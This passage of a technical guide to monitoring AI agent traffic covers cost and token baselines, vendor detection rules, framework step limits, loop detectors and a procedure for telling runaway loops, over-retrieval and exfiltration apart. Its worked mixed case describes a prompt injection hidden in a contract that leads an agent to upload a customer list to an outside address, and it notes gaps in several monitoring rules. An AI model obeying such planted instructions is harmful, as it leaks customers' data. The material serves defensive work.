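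Costs varied even more. At list prices, the median coding session cost $0.61, the mean was $9.70 and the 99th percentile was $178. The average request sent the model roughly 1.4 million input tokens, counting cached ones. That is close to the 1.76 million in the earlier example of a runaway loop, so a total that would be alarming for a customer-service agent can be ordinary for a coding agent.

In the Microsoft data, context growth slowed during long Deep Research sessions. The median context grew from 9,764 tokens at the first call to 41,045 at the eleventh, or about 3,100 tokens per call, and then to 68,118 at the thirtieth, or about 1,400 per call. The formula for cumulative input assumes equal growth at each call, so it would overestimate long sessions. Arya and colleagues also found that the context shrank at least once in 91 per cent of sessions with more than one call, so a sudden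 drop in call size is not in itself a sign of trouble.

Even with slower growth, volume is more skewed than the number of calls. If the context stayed at about 68,000 tokens after the thirtieth call, a session of 160 calls would process about 10 million tokens, while a median session of 13 calls would process about 370,000. The longer session makes 12 times as many calls but processes about 28 times as many tokens.

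Repeated searches are also common, at least across sessions. In *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*, Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined 373,678 searches by a commercial search agent. Queries that occurred more than once made up 27 per cent of distinct queries and 67 per cent of all searches. Different users often need the same information, so a loop detector should compare calls within one session. If it pooled the whole organisation's calls, it would treat most of this traffic as repetition.

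### Spending per employee

Differences between companies are larger still. In *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?*, the expense-management company Ramp uses card and bill payments from more than 70,000 of its US business customers. The top 1 per cent spent about $7,450 per employee per month on AI, about 650 times the median company's $11.38. The top 10 per cent spent $611.

These figures are at best a rough guide to data volume. They include subscriptions, which cost the same however much an employee uses them, and, according to TechInformed's report on Ramp's summer update, rented graphics processors. Prices also change. IT Brew's *A survival guide for your AI bills* cites Ramp data showing that companies' AI spending has slowed while their token use has kept growing, mostly because competition has lowered prices. If prices halve, a $20 daily limit allows twice as many tokens before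 it stops a loop.

A survey by the Atlanta Fed (2026), a regional branch of the US central bank with no monitoring product to sell, supports the general pattern. More than half of companies expected to spend at most $200 per employee in 2026, while the top 10 per cent planned to spend at least $2,800. The mean before the bank limited the influence of extreme values was $3,108, which exceeded what roughly nine in ten companies expected to spend.

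A company therefore can't safely copy another company's threshold or rely on a vendor's default. The median Ramp customer would have to spend almost nine times as much to trigger an alert set at $100 per employee per month, while a company in the top 1 per cent would trigger it in about ten hours.

### One threshold for the whole organisation

The same problem arises inside a company that runs different kinds of agent. Suppose it has 18,000 chat sessions a day like those in Microsoft's Enterprise Chat and 2,000 coding sessions like those in *TraceLab*. It uses the percentile rule described earlier to set one threshold on model calls, and accepts alerts on 1 per cent of normal sessions, or 200 a day.

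About 10 per cent of the coding sessions, or 200 a day, make more than 135 model calls in response to tool results, so the shared threshold would be at least 135 calls. Most alerts would probably concern developers doing ordinary work. A chat agent that normally makes 3 calls could also get stuck and make 135 without triggering an alert.

Separate thresholds of 52 calls for chat and about 1,100 for coding would also produce about 200 alerts a day. The stuck chat agent would trigger an alert at its 53rd call. The coding threshold is still too high to catch most loops early, so for coding agents the operator would do better to check for repeated calls that make no progress.

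Spending caps have a similar weakness. Mint reports that Uber limits each employee to $1,500 of tokens a month per coding tool. At the costs in *TraceLab*, that would pay for about 2,500 median sessions but only eight sessions at the 99th percentile. The cap limits the damage from a loop, but an employee who reaches it may have just worked on a few large projects.

### No breakdown of alerts by cause

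No published survey appears to report what share of volume alerts turned out to be exfiltration, over-retrieval or loops. The Cloud Security Alliance survey's question about false positives covered DLP alerts of every kind. Cognizant's figure combines two of the causes and covers sessions that somebody considered too expensive, whether or not they had triggered an alert. *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), a Cloud Security Alliance survey commissioned by Zenity, counts agents that exceeded their intended scope, which could involve any of the three causes or none.

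Snowflake's trial on its engineers comes closer because the company published what it found in each flagged case. But there were only three such cases, and the system looked for risky behaviour rather than unusual volume.

The usage records don't let other researchers distinguish these causes either. Arya and colleagues excluded message content from their analysis and cannot release the underlying data. Zhu and colleagues published their data, but to protect privacy they removed the text of users' messages and of tool inputs and results, keeping only its length. Other researchers can find sessions with more than a thousand tool calls but can't check whether the agent was repeating itself or fetching data it didn't need.

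A company with content logs could estimate how common each cause is by investigating a random sample of its volume alerts and recording a cause for each, including "normal" and "unknown". If a cause accounted for a quarter of alerts, a sample of 100 would be enough to estimate its share to within about 9 percentage points. Exfiltration is probably much rarer, so estimating its share would require a larger sample. If none of 300 alerts were exfiltration, the company could be 95 per cent confident that the true share was below about 1 per cent. It would also have to review some sessions that raised no alert, because small thefts would be among them.

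## Published monitoring rules and a procedure for diagnosis

A company that investigates its alerts usually starts with rules that someone else wrote. Cloud providers and security vendors publish descriptions of their rules, so an operator can see what triggers each one. None of the descriptions below includes a detection rate or a false positive rate, so an operator can't tell from them how well the rules work.

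### What vendors' rules measure

Most of Google's rules for agents look for signs of a break-in, such as malicious programs or scripts, but several track where data goes. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Threat Detection overview* lists detectors for agents that run on Google's own hosting service, most of them still in preview. One fires when an agent saves data from BigQuery, Google's database for large-scale analysis, outside the organisation. Google Cloud's sample alert for this rule includes the source table, the destination table and the query, but no byte count. The rule's description mentions no minimum size, so it should fire even if the agent copies only one row.

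Google rates this alert high severity by default. But when an agent exports BigQuery data to a storage bucket outside the organisation, the default severity is low, even though data has left the organisation in both cases. An operator who reviews only high-severity alerts would miss the export to a storage bucket.

The monitoring company Datadog publishes a rule, *Data exfiltration successful*, that depends on content. It fires when Datadog's software labels an exchange with a model as exfiltration but doesn't block it. The alert's severity is critical if a scanner finds personal data or credentials and high otherwise, so an alert for a single password could rank above one for several megabytes of text that the scanner doesn't recognise.

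Datadog calls these alerts confirmed incidents, which overstates what a classifier can establish. Its first steps include blocking the attacker's IP address. That makes sense when an outsider is typing into a public chatbot, but if the instruction was hidden in a document, the address may belong to the employee who asked the agent to read it.

Microsoft's *Alerts for AI services* includes two alerts for unusual volume. One compares a service's requests and responses with its history, and a version for agents is in preview. The other detects large numbers of identical requests. An agent that resends a growing context never sends the same request twice, so if this rule compares whole requests, it would miss the runaway loop described earlier. It would be more likely to catch a program that keeps retrying the same prompt.

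Microsoft labels both as suspected "wallet attacks", meaning attempts to run up the victim's bill. Palo Alto Networks interprets a sudden spike in requests the same way in *Potential denial of wallet abusing AI services*. Datadog's beta rule *Azure AI service high volume of chat requests* classifies a similar spike as discovery, the stage at which an attacker explores what a company has. These labels are guesses about the cause. Neither Microsoft nor Palo Alto Networks mentions that a stuck agent could trigger the same alert without an attacker.

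| Rule | What triggers it | Default severity | Cause it could reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud, external table | An agent saves BigQuery data outside the organisation | High | Exfiltration |
| Datadog, exfiltration | A classifier labels an unblocked exchange as exfiltration | Critical or high | Exfiltration |
| Microsoft, sensitive-data anomaly (preview) | A model's responses contain a type of sensitive data they didn't contain before | Medium | Exfiltration or over-retrieval |
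| Microsoft, volume anomaly | Requests and responses exceed the service's usual pattern | Medium | Any large change in model traffic |
| Microsoft, recurring requests | Many identical requests reach one service | Medium | Some loops |
| Palo Alto Networks, denial of wallet | Requests to a model spike within a short time | Low or medium | Many loops at once |

Volume rules of this kind usually watch a model or service that many sessions share. The Palo Alto Networks rule has a 30-day training period and a 10-minute test period. If the 20,000 daily sessions in the earlier example had call counts like those of the 99 baseline sessions, a model would receive about 1,500 calls every ten minutes. A stuck agent that made 40 calls in that time would add less than 3 per cent. These rules can detect a fault that affects hundreds of sessions, but an operator who wants to find one bad session has to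 count calls per session.

Sensitive-data rules have gaps too. Microsoft's anomaly alert examines the model's responses, so it wouldn't detect a file that a tool uploads straight from disk. It also doesn't fire on new services for an unspecified period, while it builds a baseline of normal activity.

None of the rules in the table measures whether an agent fetched more than its task needed. The nearest published advice comes from AWS, which recommends choosing signals to suit each type of agent. It suggests tracking outbound email volume and retrievals across customers for a customer-support agent, and the number of queries and table joins for a data-analysis agent. A sudden rise in retrievals across customers would be a good sign of the missing filter in the billing example, but AWS leaves the threshold to the operator.

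### Default limits in agent frameworks

Agent frameworks limit the number of steps rather than the amount of data. LangChain's JavaScript documentation for LangGraph gives a default limit of 25 "super-steps" per run. OpenAI's release notes for its Agents SDK give a default of 10 turns, where a turn is one model call and any tool calls that follow. CrewAI's *Agents* gives a default of 20 iterations.

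A super-step is one round of the framework's scheduler and can include several tool calls. In *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?*, a LangChain user, nirgi, logged a successful run with 17 model calls and 60 tool calls under a limit of 50 super-steps. Another forum member explained that each model call takes one super-step, and so does each round of tool calls, however many tools run in parallel. In the simplest set-up, N model calls therefore take 2N super-steps, so the default limit of 25 allows 12 model calls.

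The table applies these defaults to the 99 normal sessions and the 40-call runaway loop from the earlier sections.

| Framework | Default limit | Model calls allowed | Normal sessions cut short | Data the loop sends before it stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 25 super-steps | 12 | 18 of 99 | 0.77 MB |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | 10 turns | 10 | 34 of 99 | 0.56 MB |
| CrewAI | 20 iterations | About 20 | 3 of 99 | 1.92 MB |

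Each default would stop the loop well before it reached 7.04 MB, but OpenAI's would also interrupt a third of the normal sessions. None would affect the over-retrieval or exfiltration session, because both finish in ten calls. A step limit is also a poor indicator of volume when tools run in parallel. If each of nirgi's 60 tool calls had returned 2,000 tokens, the run would have sent about 4.4 MB, above the 4.08 MB threshold from the earlier baseline.

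Developers who find a default limit too low can raise it or turn it off. In OpenAI's toolkit, setting the number of turns to "None" removes the limit. LangChain's *GRAPH_RECURSION_LIMIT* notes that complex programs may reach the default naturally, and its example raises the limit to 1,000. That allows 500 model calls, or about 1 GB of traffic in the running example if the context never shrinks. The forum member suggests a better arrangement, with separate limits on model calls and tool calls that match what the product needs, and a much higher super-step limit as a last resort.

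Frameworks respond differently when an agent reaches its limit, and this affects the diagnosis. LangGraph and OpenAI's toolkit raise an error, although OpenAI's *Running agents* shows how a developer can return a prepared message instead. CrewAI makes the agent give its best answer. A user may then receive a plausible reply from an agent that was stuck, so the operator should log that the agent reached its limit.

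The installed version also matters. *Agent API reference*, a third-party guide, gives CrewAI's default limit as 25. Hou and colleagues found that a limit offers no protection if the developer places it outside the path that repeats.

### Repeat counts in loop detectors

Loop detectors can stop an agent sooner because they count repeated calls instead of all calls. Calute, an open-source agent library, warns after three identical calls in a row and blocks after five. When two calls alternate, it warns at four and blocks at six. The coding agent Crush uses a moving window, so an occasional different call doesn't prevent detection. A test in *fix: detect and stop tool call infinite loops*, a change to its code, checks that the detector fires when the same call appears more than five times in the last ten steps.

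OpenClaw, another open-source agent, allows more repetition before it intervenes. A changelog entry lists thresholds of 10 and 20 for alternating calls and a general cut-off after 30 repeats without progress. According to its documentation, the software issues warnings first and blocks the next round of tool calls only at the critical threshold, recording the reason.

If the agent in the running example gets stuck after ten calls, Calute's rule would end the session at about 15 calls and 1.14 MB, and Crush's at about 16 calls and 1.28 MB. OpenClaw's general cut-off would allow all 40 calls and 7.04 MB. OpenClaw's higher limit should interrupt fewer legitimate jobs, but the documentation for these projects doesn't give the number of legitimate jobs each rule interrupts.

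The projects also differ on how to treat an agent that repeatedly checks whether a job has finished. Exempting known status checks, as suggested earlier, avoids stopping legitimate waits. OpenClaw instead blocks certain status checks when they show no progress, and its developers added growing delays between checks. Delays are a sensible compromise, since an agent that starts with a one-minute wait and doubles it each time makes only about ten checks in 1,000 minutes, compared with about 1,000 if it checks every minute.

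### Saving the evidence

Whatever rule raised the alert, the investigator should save the agent's records before changing anything. AWS recommends a fixed order, starting with copying the agent's memory, active sessions and pending operations to separate storage. The investigator next revokes the agent's credentials by attaching a policy that denies everything, and then notifies other software that depends on the agent, so that it can switch to a fallback. AWS warns against merely stopping the process, because anyone could restart the agent with the same permissions.

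*Agent Behavioral Incident Response Playbook* (2026), a guide for financial firms that use Microsoft's agents, reverses the order of the first two steps for unauthorised data access. It tells staff to disable the agent immediately and then export the audit logs. That is fine for logs on a separate server, but the agent's current context may exist only in the memory of the machine that runs it and could be lost when the agent is disabled.

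AWS's order has a weakness too, because an upload can continue while the software takes the copy. If data may still be leaving, it is better to cut the agent's outbound network access first and leave the process running, which stops the transfer without erasing the memory. The investigator can then make the copy and revoke the credentials.

The copy should include the model's inputs and outputs, the inputs and results of each tool call, the network log, and the versions of the model, instructions and tools. Whoever makes the copy should also check what the export leaves out. The playbook's sample script, for example, retrieves at most 5,000 records from the past seven days, but a long loop can produce more than that, and the password leak described earlier lasted three weeks.

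### The procedure

With the records saved, the investigator can work through five questions:

1. Which flow grew? Split the total into model traffic, retrieved volume and outbound volume, and compare each with its own baseline.
2. Did any data go to a new or unauthorised destination? Check every recipient, including those that received only a few bytes, and count an outside model provider as one.
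3. Did sensitive data reach that destination? Read the content or match it against the sensitive items the agent had read.
4. Did calls repeat without progress? Compare arguments, results and verified changes, and include calls to the model itself.
5. Were the results oversized or unused? Compare what the tools returned with what the user asked for.

The investigator should check where the data went before looking for repetition, even though loops are probably much more common than thefts. A loop costs a little more with each call, but nobody can take back a customer file once an outsider has it. Checking the list of recipients is also quick. The investigator should answer all five questions even after finding a cause, because a session can have more than one.

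The table applies the procedure to the three sessions that each send 7.04 MB. It assumes that the model provider is approved for everything the agent normally reads, and that the uploaded file contains customer records.

| Question | Runaway loop | Over-retrieval | Exfiltration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model traffic (normally 0.56 MB) | 7.04 MB | 7.04 MB | 0.56 MB |
| Retrieved volume (normally 0.07 MB) | 0.31 MB | 1.37 MB | 0.07 MB |
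| Outbound volume (normally near zero) | Near zero | Near zero | 6.48 MB |
| New or unauthorised destination? | No | No | Yes |
| Sensitive data reached it? | Not applicable | Not applicable | Yes |
| Repeated calls without progress? | Yes, about 30 | No | No |
| Oversized results? | No | Yes, 19 times normal | No |

The answer to the first question separates the upload from the other two sessions, but it doesn't establish theft. If the file went to the company's own backup server at the user's request, the answer to the second question would be no and the session would be an ordinary large job. Determining intent still requires reading the text that prompted the upload.

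The over-retrieval session also needs a check for data that the provider's contract excludes. If the oversized results included any, the wasteful query was also an accidental disclosure, and the company may have to report it.

If a flow grew but the answers to the other four questions are all no, the investigator should look for a change in the baseline. As the earlier sections showed, the volume can rise after a dropped connection makes the host resend its history, after a change of model, or after someone adds an instruction to keep trying. Some sessions will remain unexplained, and it is better to record them as "unknown" than to force them into one of the three causes.

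### A mixed case

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a supplier's contract. Hidden text in the document tells the agent to upload the customer contact list to an outside address "for verification", then check a page there until the page shows success, which never happens. The agent uploads the 40 KB list from disk at its fourth model call, reads more documents, and checks the page 30 times starting at the tenth call.

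The session sends about 7.08 MB, of which the list makes up 0.6 per cent. The answer to the first question points to model traffic, so the obvious diagnosis is a loop. An investigator who stopped there would restart the agent and miss the theft. With the second question, the investigator finds an address that nobody approved, and with the third, customer data in the file sent to it. The answer to the fourth confirms the loop, and the fifth reveals nothing because the results are of normal size.

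To connect the two findings, the investigator looks for the text that came just before the upload and the first status check. In both cases, that text is in the contract. The user's request mentioned neither a contact list nor verification, so the instruction came from whoever wrote the hidden text, which makes this exfiltration, with the loop as a side effect.

An automatic loop breaker would have made this theft harder to notice. If it had stopped the agent after five repeats, the session would have sent only about 1.18 MB, below the 4.08 MB volume threshold. The log would show a loop that had been stopped, but the upload would already be complete. Every automatic stop should therefore trigger a check of the session's outbound destinations.

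For prompt injection, the playbook tells staff to establish whether the instruction came from the user, the documents or a connected source. They should then remove the contract from the agent's reach, keep a copy as evidence and search for other sessions that read it. Otherwise the restored agent could read the same instruction again.

### Starting rules

These rules give an operator somewhere to begin. Numbers marked "assumed" come from no source, and the operator should recalibrate them on local traffic.

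| Measurement | Baseline | Trigger | Likely cause | First action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient of each transfer | Approved recipients for each agent and type of data | Any transfer to a recipient not approved for that data | Exfiltration or accidental disclosure | Block the transfer, save the state, revoke credentials |
| New address | The agent's addresses over the past 30 days (assumed) | First use | Often a normal change, sometimes exfiltration | Hold the transfer and ask the task's owner |
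| Outbound volume per session | 99 normal sessions of the same kind (for an assumed 1% false positive rate) | More than the largest normal session | Bulk upload or careless sharing | Hold further uploads and inspect the content |
| Identical calls and results with no verified change | None, apart from a list of exempt status checks | Warn at 3 and stop at 5, the counts Calute uses for identical calls | Runaway loop | Save the state, stop the session, check its destinations |
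| Model calls per task | 99 normal sessions of the same kind (for an assumed 1% false positive rate) | More than the largest normal count | Loop with changing inputs, or a large job | Pause and check for progress |
| Growth in input between calls | Normal result sizes for each tool | More than 10,000 tokens, from the moderate setting that Zhang and colleagues tested | Over-retrieval or a padded result | Cap the result and record it for review |
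| Records returned per record requested | Normal ratio for the task | More than 10 (assumed) | Missing filter | Cap the rows and review the query |
| Total volume per session | 99 normal sessions of the same kind (for an assumed 1% false positive rate) | More than the largest normal session | Any of the three, or normal work | Save the records and follow the procedure |

The rule for recipients needs no volume threshold, because no amount of data is acceptable for an unauthorised recipient. It can therefore catch a leak as small as one password. Its errors come from the list of approved recipients. If someone forgets to add a new supplier, the rule will block legitimate messages until they do. If the list includes a whole service, such as a file-sharing site, the rule will allow data to go to an attacker's account on that site.

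That is why the table treats a new address differently from an unapproved recipient. Agents that browse the web routinely contact new addresses, and blocking each one would make them useless. The operator could instead allow requests that only fetch pages and hold those that upload data. A web address can also carry stolen text, as EchoLeak showed, so the software should check long addresses for sensitive items too.

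Loops are the best candidates for an automatic stop. Software can compare calls and results without judging what the data means, and an agent that is truly stuck loses no useful work when it stops. A quick stop also limits damage outside the session, since a loop that sends email or updates records repeats those actions with every pass. But if the agent is stopped halfway through a series of changes, such as after issuing a refund but before recording it, the next agent may issue the refund again. The software should therefore finish or undo the pending step before stopping the agent.

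Over-retrieval usually calls for a cap and a review, because only someone who knows the task can judge how much data it needed. If a query matches 60,000 rows, the tool could return, say, the first 500, along with the total and a request to narrow the search. An agent looking for one customer's payments can then add the missing filter, while one auditing every invoice can ask for approval or work through the rows in batches. The tool must state that the result is incomplete, or the auditing agent may check only 500 invoices and conclude that none of the 60,000 is missing.

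The playbook has no separate category for over-retrieval. It classes access beyond an agent's approved scope as unauthorised and calls for disabling the agent. That response is reasonable when restricted records have reached the wrong person, but if an agent read too many records it was entitled to see, it would shut down a working service when only one query needs fixing.

### The cost of stopping a legitimate job

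A stopped job has to start again or continue from a saved state. If a false alarm stops a normal session of 30 model calls just before the last one, and the session restarts from the beginning, the two attempts send 3.8 MB and 4.1 MB, nearly double the normal traffic. LangGraph can save its state after each step, and the forum member shows how to resume such a run with a higher limit. Resuming also gives a runaway loop a fresh allowance, so someone should check that the run was making progress before resuming it.

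Stopping the agent may interrupt other work that depends on it. Google warns that its suggested response to an exfiltration finding may affect operations. AWS recommends requiring more than one person to approve an agent's return to service, which makes a hasty restart less likely but prolongs the interruption after a false alarm.

A simple calculation can help decide which rules should act without a person. Let p be the probability that an alert is real, C the cost of interrupting a legitimate job and L the loss that a stop would prevent. Stopping is worthwhile on average if

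p > C / (C + L)

Suppose interrupting a healthy run costs $20 and a loop would waste another $5 if left alone. Stopping runs automatically then pays for itself only if at least 80 per cent of alerts are real. A volume threshold won't be that accurate, but a well-tested check for repeated calls might be. If saved state cuts the cost of a mistaken interruption to $1, the required share drops to 17 per cent.

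For a theft that would cost $50,000, the required share is 0.04 per cent. In the earlier base-rate example, about 1 volume alert in 200 was a real exfiltration, which is enough to justify a stop. But that example assumed two exfiltrations a day. If the rule caught one a year, about 1 alert in 73,000 would be real, and stopping every flagged session would cost more than it saved. The calculation also assumes that the alert arrives before the data leaves. An alert based on the session's final total comes too late to prevent the theft, but a check on the recipient can run before the transfer.

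Holding only the upload is often less disruptive than stopping the whole agent. The agent can continue with steps that don't depend on the upload while someone checks the recipient, and a mistaken hold delays the job rather than losing it.

Before letting a rule stop sessions, an operator can run it for two weeks (assumed) in a mode that only records what it would have done. Reviewing the recorded sessions gives a first estimate of p. AWS also recommends testing the containment steps every quarter. The test could replay the three equal-volume sessions and the mixed case on dummy data to check that the loop breaker doesn't close the mixed case before anyone has seen the upload.
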